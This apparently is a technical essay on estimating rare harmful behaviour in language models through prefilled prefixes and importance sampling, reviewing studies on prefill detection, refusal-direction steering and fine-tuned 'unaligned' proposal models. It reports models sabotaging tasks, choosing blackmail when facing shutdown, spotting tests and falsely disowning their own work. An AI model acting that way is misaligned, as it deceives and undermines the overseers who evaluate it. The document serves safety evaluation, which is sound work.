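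Steady errors do occur. In *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Zhou and Lan (2026) generated text with a model whose numbers they had compressed to 8 bits, then scored it at higher precision. The discrepancy stayed near 0.02 nats per token and reached 8.9 nats on long responses, a factor of about 7,300 in probability. Such gaps tend to accumulate because, on average, the program that sampled a text assigns it a higher probability than a program with a slightly different distribution does. If an evaluator samples prefixes with one program and computes q with another, q will therefore tend to be too small and the weights too large.

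For q, the evaluator should record each token's log-probability when it is sampled. For p, the evaluator should score prefixes with the same software and precision used to serve users, because these are part of the deployed model. If two programs are unavoidable, engineers can make their probabilities agree exactly. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) reports identical probabilities for every token in vLLM and FSDP after the underlying numerical routines in both were replaced. Fixing the order of operations slows computation somewhat. Short prefixes also protect against mismatches, with less overhead, as the table shows.

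### Models that only their developers can score

Outside evaluators of the leading commercial models mostly can't carry out this procedure. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove requests for log-probabilities, and temperature and top-p settings, whenever reasoning is on. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol have no setting that turns reasoning off. GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Luna do, but the log-probabilities then come from a model that answers without reasoning, which may behave quite differently from the one most people use. The guide mentions no way to make a model continue a half-written answer.

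Anthropic's OpenAI-compatible interface ignores requests for log-probabilities and returns an empty field. Anthropic's withdrawal of prefilling also applies to the cloud services that offer Claude, according to the software company Agno's change log, *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026). Forcing the reasoning is no easier, because recent models tie each block of reasoning to the conversation before it, and some also tie it to the customer's account, according to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*. Developers can still insert a completed turn written by another company's model, so an evaluator can give Claude a forged agent history but cannot compute how likely Claude was to produce it.

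Google's current rules are harder to establish. In a thread on Google's developer forum, *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, a user reports that the OpenAI-compatible interface rejected a request for log-probabilities from Gemini 2.0 Flash, now an old model.

Partial access to the model can be enough to compute a prefix's probability. If a provider allows prefilling and returns the probabilities of the few most likely next tokens, the evaluator can look up the probability of each prefix token in turn, prefilling the tokens before it. When a token is missing from the list, the evaluator learns only that its probability is no higher than the lowest one shown. If sampling uses temperature or truncation, the provider would also have to say whether the listed probabilities already include their effects.

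Without log-probabilities, the evaluator can only count how often an opening appears in unforced outputs, and plain sampling misses rare openings just as it misses rare harms. Counting works better for broad groups of openings than for exact strings. Scoring prefixes with a similar open model is unreliable because the differences between the two models multiply over the prefix, as numerical errors do, and are usually much larger than those errors. The provider could instead score each prefix with its own template and sampling software and return one total log-probability. The evaluator would not need to see the model's weights or its full token distributions.

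## Grouping prefixes when exact strings are too improbable

The exact probability of a long prefix is nearly always tiny, even if the model often does what the prefix describes. Suppose a model opened every run with a plan to sabotage its task but varied the wording, with an average entropy of 0.5 nats per token. (Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, and equals the average of −log p over the tokens it samples.) A typical 100-token opening would then have a log-probability of about −50, or a probability of 2 × 10⁻²². An evaluator who added up the probabilities of a thousand such openings would get a lower bound of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ on the probability that the model opens with a sabotage plan, when the true probability is 1.

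Random draws from a known proposal avoid this problem in principle, because the weights scale the sample up to all the wordings the proposal could have produced. But for many test prefixes, nobody knows q, the probability that the proposal would produce them. The alternative is to count how often the model writes anything with the same meaning as the prefix, instead of estimating the probability of the exact wording.

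### Multiplying two rates

Let S be a set of prefixes with something in common, such as reasoning that states an intention to sabotage, and let P(S) be the probability that the model opens with any member of S. The harm that passes through S is then

P(H and S) = Σ p(z | x) r(z), summed over z in S = P(S) × r̄(S)

where r̄(S) is the average continuation rate over the model's own prefixes in S, each weighted by how often the model writes it. The equation is exact. To estimate P(S), the evaluator runs the model unforced and has a classifier check which openings belong to S. This requires no token probabilities, and the evaluator can stop each run once the opening is complete, which saves a lot of money on tasks that take hours. Forced prefixes supply the estimate of r̄(S).

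Both estimates have to cut the output at the same point. A model might state its intention after 40 tokens or after 4,000, so one workable rule is to end the prefix with the first sentence that states it. Many tests cut much later. In a test of whether models continue misaligned behaviour, Wang and colleagues cut each transcript just before a message chosen at random from the last quarter of the messages that showed misalignment, so most of the misbehaviour had already happened in the history the model was given. The continuation rate after such a history should not be multiplied by the frequency of a first statement of intent.

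Suppose 10,000 unforced runs contain no member of S. If P(S) were above 0.0003, the chance of this would be below 5%, so the evaluator can be 95% confident that P(S) is at most 0.0003. Multiplying by the 7% continuation rate that UK AISI measured for Mythos Preview gives a bound of about 0.00002, which covers only harm that follows a stated intention to sabotage. If the evaluator doesn't trust the 7%, r̄(S) could be as high as 1 and the bound stays at 0.0003. Seeing no harm in 10,000 complete runs would also give a bound of 0.0003, so the 14-fold improvement comes entirely from the 7%.

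The 7% is also an estimate, and treating it as exact overstates the confidence in the product. If it came from 7 harmful continuations in 100 independent trials, an evaluator could use a 97.5% upper limit for each factor. These limits are 0.00037 for P(S) and about 14% for r̄(S). Their product, about 0.00005, is an upper limit with at least 95% confidence, provided the forced prefixes are a fair substitute for natural ones.

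Grouping is more useful when members of S do turn up. If 20 of the 10,000 runs open with one, P(S) is about 0.002. With a continuation rate of 1%, the estimate is 0.00002. At that rate, 10,000 complete runs would most likely show no harm. The evaluator can also continue each of the 20 natural prefixes many times to check the forced rate.

### The assumption behind the product

The forced-prefix test measures the average of r(z) over the members of S it includes, weighted by how often it used each one. The product is correct only if this average equals r̄(S), the average over the members the model writes on its own.

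The two averages can differ even if the model behaves the same way after a prefix it wrote as after the same prefix when forced. Suppose S contains firm plans, which lead to harm half the time, and passing thoughts, which lead to harm 1% of the time. If 90% of the model's own prefixes in S are passing thoughts, r̄(S) is 5.9%. If 90% of the forced prefixes are firm plans, the test gives 45%, nearly eight times r̄(S).

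Averaging over scenarios can cause an error in the other direction. A model probably writes most of its own sabotage openings in the few scenarios where something about the task encourages sabotage, whereas a test usually spreads its forced prefixes evenly across scenarios. If the continuation rate is 60% in those few scenarios and 7% on average, the product is too low by a factor of almost nine. Estimating P(S) and r̄(S) separately for each scenario and averaging the products removes this error, but leaves fewer runs for each estimate.

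A narrower S makes its members more alike, so the averages are more likely to agree, but those members also appear less often and are harder to count. If S contains only one string, the averages must agree, but P(S) is the tiny exact probability the evaluator was trying to avoid.

### When forced and natural prefixes are equivalent

For a single token sequence, forced and natural prefixes produce the same next-token distribution by construction, because the model's input does not record who wrote the tokens. (Numerical differences between programs can still change the distribution slightly.)

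A forced prefix might clash with an intention the model formed before it started writing, but the same clash occurs when the model samples that prefix itself. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) found something like such an intention in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. When asked to think of a food and explain why it is interesting, the model had largely settled on a food before its first word. It computes this plan from the prompt, so the plan is also present in the rare run where the model settles on another food but happens to sample the words "Haggis is", and the model then responds to the clash as it would if those words had been forced.

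Their experiments on whether the model could report a prefill support this. They prefilled answers with 4 to 15 tokens on a topic the model had not chosen, then asked it whether the start of its answer had been inserted. In the five subject areas they studied most closely, it gave "prefilled" a probability between 0.56 and 0.99. When they replaced the model's stored representation of the question with one that matched the inserted topic, the probability fell below 0.01 in four areas and to 0.16 in the fifth. In all eight areas tested, the reverse swap made the model report a prefill in an answer it had written freely. The model's report therefore depended on whether the answer fitted its plan, regardless of who had written it.

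The equivalence therefore covers prefill awareness too, and exact-string estimates, including the lower bound, need no correction for it.

The match has to include the context, the chat markers and the part of the output where the text appears. Wang and colleagues could not insert text into the private reasoning of some commercial models, so they opened a visible reasoning tag inside the answer instead. When they let Claude Opus 4.5 explain why it thought such a response had been tampered with, 97% of the explanations cited an unusual structure, mainly this tag. A model that puts its reasoning in a separate field rarely writes such a tag.

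The grouped estimator lacks this protection because it uses the forced strings in S to stand in for the ones the target model would write itself. A forced string is typically one the model would almost never write. If the model reacts to how unfamiliar a string looks, it may behave differently after the forced strings than after its own.

### How models react to unfamiliar text

G. and Lindsey had five models answer the same 20 prompts, then ran each model over every model's answers and recorded the entropy of its next-token predictions. Each model had its lowest entropy on its own text. G. and Lindsey report that, across model families and sizes, entropy is three to four times lower on a model's own text than on other text. The effect was essentially absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest in those with about 70 billion. The version of Llama without chat training did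 not show the effect.

Part of the effect comes from an internal signal that tracks how improbable the latest token was. When the researchers pushed the model's activations towards high values of this signal, its predictions became more spread out. A forced prefix full of unlikely tokens therefore changes the distribution of what follows, although the wider spread could make harm more or less likely. The experiments used simple prompts and models much less capable than current ones.

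Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, come closer to testing the grouped estimator's assumption. They gave open reasoning models a scenario in which the model faces shutdown and can blackmail an executive, and another about whistleblowing. They inserted sentences into the reasoning to discourage these acts, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern. The sentences were handwritten, taken from another model, or taken from the same model's reasoning in a different run. For comparison, they had the model generate many possible next sentences at the same point and kept those with the intended meaning.

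The sentences from outside the run changed the rates of blackmail and whistleblowing very little. The resampled ones had much larger effects, and for some targets eliminated the behaviour. In the blackmail scenario, the reasoning continued as if nothing had been inserted after 25% to 28% of the outside sentences, compared with 11% of the resampled ones. The model's own sentences from other runs did no better than handwritten ones, which shows that a sentence also has to fit the reasoning before it, even if the same model wrote it.

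So forced and natural members of the same group had different effects in this experiment, although the grouped estimator assumes their effects are the same. The evidence is indirect, because the sentences discouraged harm and appeared partway through the reasoning. Macar and colleagues also used only a rough measure of similarity to match sentences by meaning, so the forced and natural sentences may have differed in content as well as origin.

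Their results also matter for choosing S. Sentences about self-preservation had almost no effect on whether the models chose blackmail, while sentences that set out a plan had a larger effect. An evaluator who defined S by statements such as "my primary goal is survival" would be grouping runs by a feature that does little to predict what the model does next.

### The prefill-awareness study

Wang and colleagues measured prefill awareness directly. They used questions with little at stake, such as whether the model prefers indie or blockbuster games, because a model that abandons a harmful prefill may just be refusing to do harm. They started with 1,527 questions, each in seven phrasings, and kept those on which the target model chose the same option all seven times, which left 652 for Opus 4.5. They then inserted text that argued for or against the model's usual choice in its reasoning,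 at the start of its answer, or as a complete earlier turn.

The model was asked afterwards whether any of its text had been inserted, and had to answer immediately, without reasoning. Answering "not me" counted as detection. Resistance meant that the model's final choice differed from the one the inserted text argued for, whether or not it reported an insertion. The table gives Opus 4.5's results for text that argued against its usual choice.

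| Where the text went | Detected | Detected but followed the text | Resisted without detecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 34% | 11% | 25% |
| Start of the answer | 35% | 28% | 12% |
| Earlier turn | 9% | 4% | 28% |

Opus 4.5 never disowned text it had written, so its false positive rate was 0%. It resisted text inserted in its reasoning in 48.6% of cases. The detection rates probably underestimate what it can do. With the question that drew out the most detection, it identified 95% of the insertions in its reasoning.

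Detection and resistance were only loosely related, with a correlation of 0.08 across all models, places and directions. They depended on different features of the text. Having another model rephrase the text without changing its argument multiplied the odds that Opus 4.5 would detect it by about 4.7, but had little consistent effect on resistance. Arguing against the model's preference instead of for it multiplied the odds of resistance by about 32, but the odds of detection by only 1.7.

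Much of the resistance may therefore come from the model returning to the option it ordinarily prefers. This alone does not bias the grouped estimator, because a model that started arguing for the wrong option without being forced might also switch back, and r̄(S) should include those reversals. The estimator is biased only if the model reverses more or less often after forced prefixes than after its own.

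Another test used 331 higher-stakes questions about power-seeking, deception and everyday ethics. Opus 4.5's resistance to text inserted in its reasoning rose to 86.8%, but its detection accuracy fell from 67% to 53%, where 50% is chance. When it objected, it called the question loaded or treated the inserted view as its own mistake. Essentially none of its responses identified the text as someone else's.

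The most worrying result for forced-prefix tests comes from the misalignment transcripts. Another model had written 500 histories of AI agents doing things like stealing model weights or sabotaging research. After continuing them, Opus 4.5 answered "not me" for 88%. But this test has no control, because Wang and colleagues had no transcripts of Opus 4.5 misbehaving this badly on its own. A model that denies writing anything incriminating would get the same score without recognising a single prefill. False denials do occur elsewhere, as when Claude Opus 4.6 disowned most of its own successful work on a set of ordinary programming tasks.

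The testing software can also reveal a prefill. Inspect, the Institute's evaluation framework, added hidden tags containing encoded data to some GPT-5.2 messages when it reloaded them from saved logs. The tags appeared only in the raw requests, so a researcher using the transcript viewer would have missed them. Opus 4.5 sometimes cited them as evidence that it had not written the messages. On chat transcripts, removing the tags cut its attribution rate from 34% to 10%. On programming tasks the rate rose from 43% to 51%, but with only 47 transcripts in each condition this may be noise.

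Models also rarely act on such suspicions unprompted. Wang and colleagues gave 14 models a set of conversations, most with one assistant turn replaced, and simply asked them to continue. Fewer than 1% of each model's responses mentioned tampering, and the models continued the altered conversations about as readily as the originals. But the conversations were mostly harmless, so an obvious attempt at sabotage could still have a larger effect.

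### Which way the bias runs

For safety, a forced continuation rate that is too low is worse than one that is too high, because it makes the product understate the risk. Prefill awareness could lower the rate in this way. When Wang and colleagues warned Opus 4.5 that some of its text might have been inserted, its resistance to text that went against its preference rose by 17 to 45 percentage points, depending on where the text was. Suspicion can therefore change what the model does, even though detection and resistance hardly correlate without the warning. If the Macar results carry over to harmful sentences, they also suggest that the forced rate could be too low, because a plan that doesn't fit the model's own reasoning would influence it less than one that does.

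Other effects push the rate up. Opus 4.5 often detected the forced text at the start of its answer and followed it anyway, and a model that treats the prefix as a story or a role might continue it more readily than if it took the prefix seriously. Test prefixes often describe more determined sabotage than a model would be likely to start on its own, although the model might also notice and correct blatant sabotage more easily.

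The overall direction is unknown, and probably differs between models. Newer models were more likely to stop misbehaving in the misalignment transcripts. GPT-5.2 avoided continuing in about 94% of cases, compared with about 58% for the much older Claude 3 Haiku. Wang and colleagues note that this could be because newer models behave better, but also because they are better at spotting prefills or tests.

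The possible underestimate is limited because r̄(S) can't exceed 1. A measured rate of 7% can be at most about 14 times too low, and a rate of 1% at most 100 times too low. An evaluator can therefore report both the product and the upper bound obtained by setting r̄(S) to 1. The gap between them is how much too low the product could be if the forced prefixes aren't representative.

### Making forced prefixes more natural

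The easiest improvements are to the format. The evaluator can put reasoning in the model's real reasoning field, use the deployed system's tools and templates, and compare the raw requests with those from an unforced run. That comparison would have exposed the hidden tags.

Imitating the target model's style also helps. Wang and colleagues had Opus 4.5 write the inserted text, first from instructions alone and then with five of its own ordinary responses as examples. With the examples, its detection rates fell from 34%, 35% and 9% to 6%, 0% and 0%. Resistance fell by less, so low detection is encouraging but does not establish that the continuation rates match.

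Resampling, as Macar and colleagues did it, produces more natural prefixes because the target model generates them in context. If the evaluator lets the model write freely from the original context and keeps only the openings that belong to S, those openings come in the right proportions by definition. This takes about 1/P(S) attempts for each prefix kept, or 10,000 attempts if P(S) is one in 10,000. Resampling from a point partway through an existing run takes fewer attempts when openings with the intended meaning are common there, but the resulting prefixes are natural only given the text before that point.

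An evaluator who can read token probabilities can also compare a forced prefix's average surprise per token, −log p, with the average entropy of the model's predictions. The two are equal in text sampled from the model at its normal settings. If a prefix has an average surprise of 3 nats where the model's entropy averages 0.5, the model would hardly ever produce anything like it. However, a bland prefix can pass this check and still describe an unusual kind of plan.

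An evaluator can test the assumption on a milder behaviour that the model shows often enough to study, such as considering a careless shortcut. If 5% of unforced runs open that way, 2,000 runs supply about 100 natural prefixes. The evaluator continues each one many times, does the same with forced prefixes of the same kind, and compares how often the two sets lead to harm. If the natural rate is 12% and the forced rate is 4%, the method understates that harm by a factor of three. The factor for sabotage could be different, but if the method fails on careless shortcuts, there is little reason to trust its 7% estimate for sabotage.

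## Choosing the source of the prefixes

Reweighted estimates are correct on average for any source that can produce every harmful opening, but some sources need far more trials than others to give a useful estimate. A good source produces openings that often lead to harm and that the target model might plausibly write itself. A villain's monologue may lead to harm every time an evaluator forces it, but if the target would write it with probability 10⁻⁴⁰, it adds almost nothing to P(H).

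Yang and colleagues split the error of an estimate along these lines. They worked with whole outputs, but the algebra is the same for prefixes. Let Q(H) be the raw rate of harm in the test, and let V be the variance of the weights among the harmful trials, divided by the square of their average. With N trials,

(standard error / P(H))² = [ (1 + V) / Q(H) − 1 ] / N

In plain sampling, every weight is 1, so V is zero, but Q(H) equals P(H), which is tiny. Forcing prefixes raises Q(H) and usually V, so it saves trials only if Q(H) rises by a factor larger than 1 + V.

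### The best possible proposal

Suppose the evaluator runs one continuation per prefix. The variance of a single weighted result is

Σ p(z | x)² r(z) / q(z | x) − P(H)²

Only the sum depends on q, and it equals the average over q of (p√r / q)². An average of squares is never smaller than the square of the average, which here is (Σ p√r)². The two are equal only when p√r / q is the same for every prefix with a nonzero r, so the best proposal is

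q(z | x) = p(z | x) √r(z) / Σ p(z′ | x) √r(z′)

In *Importance Sampling and its Optimality for Stochastic Simulation Models*, Chen and Choe (2017) proved a general version of this for engineering simulations with partly random outcomes and used it to study wind turbine reliability.

In the earlier example, the model opens with a careless shortcut (b) in 1% of runs and goes on to do harm in 2% of those. It opens with planned sabotage (c) in 0.1% of runs and goes on to do harm in 40% of those. The table compares four ways of allocating 1,000 trials in this example.

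| Proposal | Share of b | Share of c | Standard error, as a share of P(H) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 1% | 0.1% | 129% |
| Proportional to p × r | 33% | 67% | 13.2% |
| Even split | 50% | 50% | 11.1% |
| Proportional to p × √r | 69% | 31% | 10.3% |

The square root does better than drawing in proportion to p × r because it moves trials towards b, where the results are noisier. Drawing in proportion to p × r gives each kind of opening the same share of the trials as it has of the actual harm, but chance still decides what follows each prefix. With a third of the trials on b, only about seven of them end in harm, so each one has a large effect on the estimate. *Optimality in Noisy Importance Sampling* (Llorente, Martino and colleagues, 2022) reaches a similar conclusion for noisy measurements in general, finding that the best proposals sample more where the noise is greater.

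Sampling more continuations from each prefix reduces this noise. With m continuations per prefix, the best proposal is proportional to p × √(r² + r(1 − r)/m), which approaches p × r as m grows. If the evaluator knew each r(z) exactly, drawing prefixes in proportion to p × r would make every weighted result equal P(H).

No one can sample directly from the ideal distribution, because it requires r for every possible prefix, and r is what the test is supposed to measure. Chen and Choe suggest two rounds. The analyst fits a statistical model to rough data on r from a pilot round, then draws prefixes for the second round in proportion to p × √(estimated r). The pilot has to be large enough to fit a good model but small enough to leave enough of the budget for the second round. When the prefixes are text, even a good predictor of r doesn't provide a way to generate them one token at a time with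 the right probabilities.

The usual compromise is to start with a family of distributions that the analyst can both sample from and compute, then choose the member closest to the ideal (LLorente and Martino, 2025, *Optimality in importance sampling*).

### An early test on inputs

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tried importance sampling on small language models by replacing the unknown rate with a score the model computes anyway. Working at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, they estimated how often a random input would make a particular token the model's top choice for the next one. The model always returned its top choice, so all the randomness was in the input. Their proposals had the form

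q(input) ∝ p(input) × exp(score / T)

where the score measures how strongly the input favours the chosen token, and a smaller T pushes the proposal harder towards such inputs. One method scored each input position separately. The other scored the input as a whole and changed it one token at a time in a random walk.

They tested models with one, two and four layers on eight kinds of random input, choosing tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They measured these probabilities by running about four billion random inputs per case. Each method could run the model only about 65,000 times, so plain sampling would rarely find most of these tokens. Both versions of importance sampling beat the methods that extrapolated from the model's internal activations. The version that scores positions separately worked better on the smaller models, while the version that uses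 a random walk worked better on the larger ones.

Importance sampling fails if the search never finds an input that triggers the event. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton) gives the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Finding an input with a given hash is infeasible, although the probability of that hash is easy to work out. Parulekar and Liu (2026) note in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that, in practice, these methods often returned zero for the rarest tokens. They also criticise the scoring because Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates before comparing them, using a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which an evaluator would not have. The results are therefore better evidence of how the methods rank than of how accurate their estimates would be.

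### How long the prefix should be

A longer prefix can commit the model further to the harm, which raises r(z), but each extra token multiplies the weight by another ratio, usually below 1. On average the two effects cancel, because at any length

P(H) = Q(H) × average weight among the harmful trials

If longer prefixes raise the raw rate from 1% to 50%, the average weight among harmful trials falls to a fiftieth of what it was, which offsets the higher raw rate. The problem is that the weights also become more uneven, not that they are small.

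Suppose P(H) is 1 in 10,000, and each token from the source changes the logarithm of the weight by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.3. If these changes are independent and roughly normal, 1 + V equals e^(0.09t) after t tokens. The table combines this formula with made-up raw rates that rise quickly and then level off.

| Tokens from the source | Raw rate Q(H) | 1 + V | Trials for a 10% standard error |
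|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain sampling) | 0.01% | 1 | 1,000,000 |
| 5 | 2% | 1.6 | 7,700 |
| 20 | 20% | 6.0 | 2,900 |
| 50 | 40% | 90 | 22,000 |
| 100 | 50% | 8,100 | 1,600,000 |

Here 20 tokens is the best of the five prefix lengths, and 100 tokens is worse than not forcing a prefix at all. The useful length depends on how much the source and target models differ in the probabilities they assign to the prefix's tokens. Tokens that are nearly certain under both models hardly change the weight, so a long prefix can still work if the probabilities differ at only a few tokens. Agent trajectories of thousands of tokens written by an unrelated model are almost certainly far too long.

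### Steering the target model

The model switching that Angell and colleagues presented at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, amounts to a forced-prefix test with known weights. To make the altered model that writes the opening, they changed the target's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next. They ran the target on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests, averaged the activations for each set, and took the difference. This gave a candidate "refusal direction" for each layer and token position they examined. They kept a direction whose removal made the model comply with harmful requests while barely changing its output on harmless ones. If u is that direction, scaled to length 1, the altered model replaces each activation v with

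v − s (u · v) u

where the steering strength s runs from 0 (no change) to 1 (complete removal). This needs no training.

The proposal has two other settings. One is a mixing share a. For each token before the switch, the software draws from a blend of the target's distribution (share a) and the altered model's (share 1 − a). The other is the switch point t, after which the target writes alone. Writing q_s for the altered model, the weight is

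w = Π p(yᵢ | x, y₁…yᵢ₋₁) / [ a p(yᵢ | x, y₁…yᵢ₋₁) + (1 − a) q_s(yᵢ | x, y₁…yᵢ₋₁) ], for i from 1 to t

Stronger steering makes harm more common but moves the text further from what the target would write. To balance the three settings, Angell and colleagues used the cross-entropy method, a standard tool for rare events. For whole outputs the ideal proposal is the distribution of the target's own harmful answers, and the method looks for the settings that give those answers the highest average log-probability. Such answers are rare, so the researchers generated a pilot sample with randomly chosen settings and computed, for every combination on a grid,

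score = average of w(y) h(y) log q(y)

where w(y) corrects for how the pilot produced each answer, h(y) is 1 for harmful answers and 0 otherwise, and q(y) is the answer's probability under the settings being scored. This reuses the same pilot answers for every combination. They tuned on 10% of the requests and used a single combination for all of them. In a comparison with other steering strengths at 500 samples, the selected proposal had the lowest mean squared error on all five target models.

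Those targets were open models from Meta, Alibaba, Microsoft and the Allen Institute for AI, with 1 billion to about 14 billion parameters. The test used 313 requests from StrongREJECT, a benchmark of harmful requests, without any jailbreaks. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. With 10,000 random samples per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests. Many requests therefore had a low but measurable rate of harmful answers.

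For most requests, 1,000 reweighted samples gave about the same estimate as 10,000 plain ones. Angell and colleagues report that reweighting needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples overall, and that 500 were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. At that rate, 500 plain samples would have about a 5% chance of including any harmful answer. They also estimated rates of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination on two models, with 20 questions for each trait. The reduction was larger for sycophancy, which was rarer.

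### How far the results reach

The comparison left out every request for which the 10,000 plain samples contained no harmful answer. That removed about 82% of the requests for Olmo-3-7B and about 73% for Phi-4. These were the rarest cases, for which importance sampling would be most useful. It also distorts the comparison for the rare cases that remain. A request with a true rate of 3 in 100,000 has about a 26% chance of producing a harmful answer in 10,000 samples, and if it does, the reference value is at least 1 in 10,000. A correct estimate would then look too low. Some of the paper's estimates are far too small to check with 10,000 samples, including 5 × 10⁻¹² for Phi-4 on one request.

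The method also requires access to the model's activations, so outside evaluators can't use it on closed models. Angell and colleagues suggest looking for sources of prefixes that need only prefilling and token probabilities. One candidate is the target model itself, instructed to misbehave. In all their tests, the model answered single questions without reasoning or tools.

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) compared the method with their own in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. With 1,024 samples, the method's average estimates for three categories of harm on Llama-3.1-8B were off by 31%, 44% and 129%. But their altered model produced harm in only 2.3%, 1.9% and 0.4% of samples, compared with 2.6%, 3.8% and 0.25% for the target model. Steering had therefore reduced harm in the first two categories and barely increased it in the third. Plain sampling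 with the same budget would have had a standard error of 16% to 19% in the first two. The poor results may reflect bad tuning, although an evaluator could make the same mistake.

In another of their experiments, steering did make the event common, but the estimates were still less precise than those from plain sampling. A model with 33 million parameters, trained on children's stories, wrote a toxic continuation of a certain prompt about once in 80,000 attempts. The steered version did so 45% of the time. Over repeated runs of 14,336 samples, the estimates from steering had a standard deviation of 3.7 × 10⁻⁵, compared with about 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ for plain sampling. The weights on the samples were so uneven that they cancelled the benefit of seeing more toxic continuations.

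A proposal can also fit one definition of harm too closely. On another story prompt, the method's estimate was within about 3% of the reference. Liu and colleagues then lowered the judge's threshold, which made the event about 6.6 times as common. The same samples now gave an estimate that was 58% too low, because the steered model had concentrated on the most toxic stories and rarely wrote the milder ones that now counted. An evaluator who changes the judge should therefore tune the proposal again.

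### Mixing in the target's own prefixes

Letting the target write some of the prefixes limits how large a weight can get. Suppose the evaluator decides once per trial who writes the whole prefix: the target with probability a, or the altered model with probability 1 − a. The mixed proposal is at least a × p for every prefix, so

w = p / [ a p + (1 − a) q ] ≤ 1/a

*A weight-bounded importance sampling method for variance reduction* (2018) gives this proof for what statisticians call defensive importance sampling. With a share of 0.1, no weight can exceed 10. The evaluator has to score each prefix under both models, whichever one wrote it, because the weight's denominator contains both probabilities.

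Mixing token by token, as Angell and colleagues did, gives much weaker protection. The bound of 1/a then applies to each token's ratio, so the weight, which is the product of t ratios, is bounded by (1/a)^t. For 20 tokens and a share of 0.1, that is 10²⁰. Weights rarely come close to that bound, but the difference matters for openings that the altered model avoids. If the altered model gives almost no probability to any token of a 20-token opening, token-by-token mixing produces that opening at about 10⁻²⁰ of its natural frequency, while whole-prefix mixing still produces it at a tenth of that frequency.

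Mixing whole prefixes with a share of a = 0.1 increases the average squared weighted result by at most 11% compared with the altered model alone, because q in the mixture is never less than (1 − a) times the altered model's probability. *Optimal mixture weights in multiple importance sampling* (2014) recommends including a safe distribution in the mixture, but warns that the variance can be much larger than that of the best single proposal when that proposal is almost perfect, which is unlikely for a language model. *Error Bounds for Importance Sampling with Estimated Proposal Distributions* (2026) derives an error bound for learned proposals in which one term shrinks and another grows as the share of the safe distribution increases. The share that minimises the bound is larger when the learned proposal is less accurate.

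Mixing limits the weights but does not ensure that rare openings appear in the tests. Suppose the target writes a harmful opening once in 10,000 runs and the altered model writes it once in a billion. Without mixing, the opening's weight would be 100,000, and a single appearance could badly distort the estimate. If the target supplies a tenth of the openings, the weight falls to about 10, but the opening still has only about a 1% chance of appearing in 1,000 trials. The estimate will probably be too low, and the evaluator will see no unusual weights that suggest an error.

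### Training a proposal by changing the weights

Steering changes the model along only one direction, and the cross-entropy method needs a pilot sample that already contains harmful outputs. Yang and colleagues avoid both restrictions with Iterative Unalignment, published in September 2026. They train a copy of the target model until the rare event becomes common, then use the copy as the proposal. They train it with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs little compute and adds a small set of adjustable weights to the model.

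At first the copy almost never produces the event, so a yes-or-no judgement gives the training nothing to work with. Yang and colleagues therefore use a separate score, called a surrogate, that changes smoothly as the copy gets closer to the event. If the event is that a certain token appears somewhere in the output, the surrogate is the average log-probability the copy gives that token at each position. In each of 300 steps, the copy writes 128 outputs and the training adjusts it to increase

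average of [ surrogate − λ × departure from the target ]

The departure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the copy's next-token distribution and the target's, summed over the positions in the output. This penalty makes the copy less likely to repeat a few easy ways of producing the event. The software uses the effective sample size to judge how even the weights are, raising λ when they are too uneven and lowering it when they are more even than necessary. After training, the researchers sample new outputs from the copy and apply the ordinary weighted estimator with the yes-or-no definition of the event.

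They chose this penalty even though another measure of difference, the chi-square divergence, appears directly in the variance formula. The chi-square divergence depends most on outputs that the target might write but the copy almost never does. A sample from the copy usually misses these outputs, so the measured divergence is misleadingly low when the copy covers the target's outputs poorly.

Testing a method on events this rare requires reliable reference values. For single tokens, Yang and colleagues let the target write normally and added up the probability it gave the token at each position until the token appeared. Every run contributes to this sum, whether or not the token appears, so the reference values were accurate to about 1% even for the rarest events. They tested 319 events with probabilities down to about one in a billion. The events required a single token, several tokens,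 or a high score from a profanity classifier.

For single tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷ in 50-token outputs, the method needed about 1,100 samples to get within a factor of ten of the true probability in 95% of repeated estimates, while plain sampling needed about 92 million. Training uses much of the method's computation, but even with training included, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling at every accuracy level and output length shown.

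The savings were much smaller for events that required three tokens:

| Event in a 10-token output | Probability | Fewer samples by a factor of | Efficiency gain including training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the", "was" and "and", in that order | 2.6 × 10⁻³ | 12 | 0.017 |
| "the", "was" and "connect", in that order | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 2,090 | 35 |
| "the", "was" and "connect", in any order | 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 196 | 11 |

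For the most common of these events, training made the method use about 59 times as much compute as plain sampling. Allowing the tokens in any order reduced the gain for the rare event, because the copy then had to cover more ways of producing it. Sabotage can happen in far more ways than three tokens can be arranged, so the gain may be smaller there too.

Yang and colleagues also used small models: GPT-2 Small, with about 120 million parameters, and a version of Gemma-2 with about 2.6 billion. Measuring how much the estimates vary takes many repetitions, and the single-token tests alone needed about 25 million model passes on batches of 128 texts. Gains were generally smaller on Gemma-2. Yang and colleagues did not compare their method directly with that of Angell and colleagues, but they trained a simple steering vector with their own objective. It lost more of its advantage than the full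 method as the accuracy requirement tightened. Fitting the same kind of vector with a version of the cross-entropy method gave no measurable gain on 50-token outputs.

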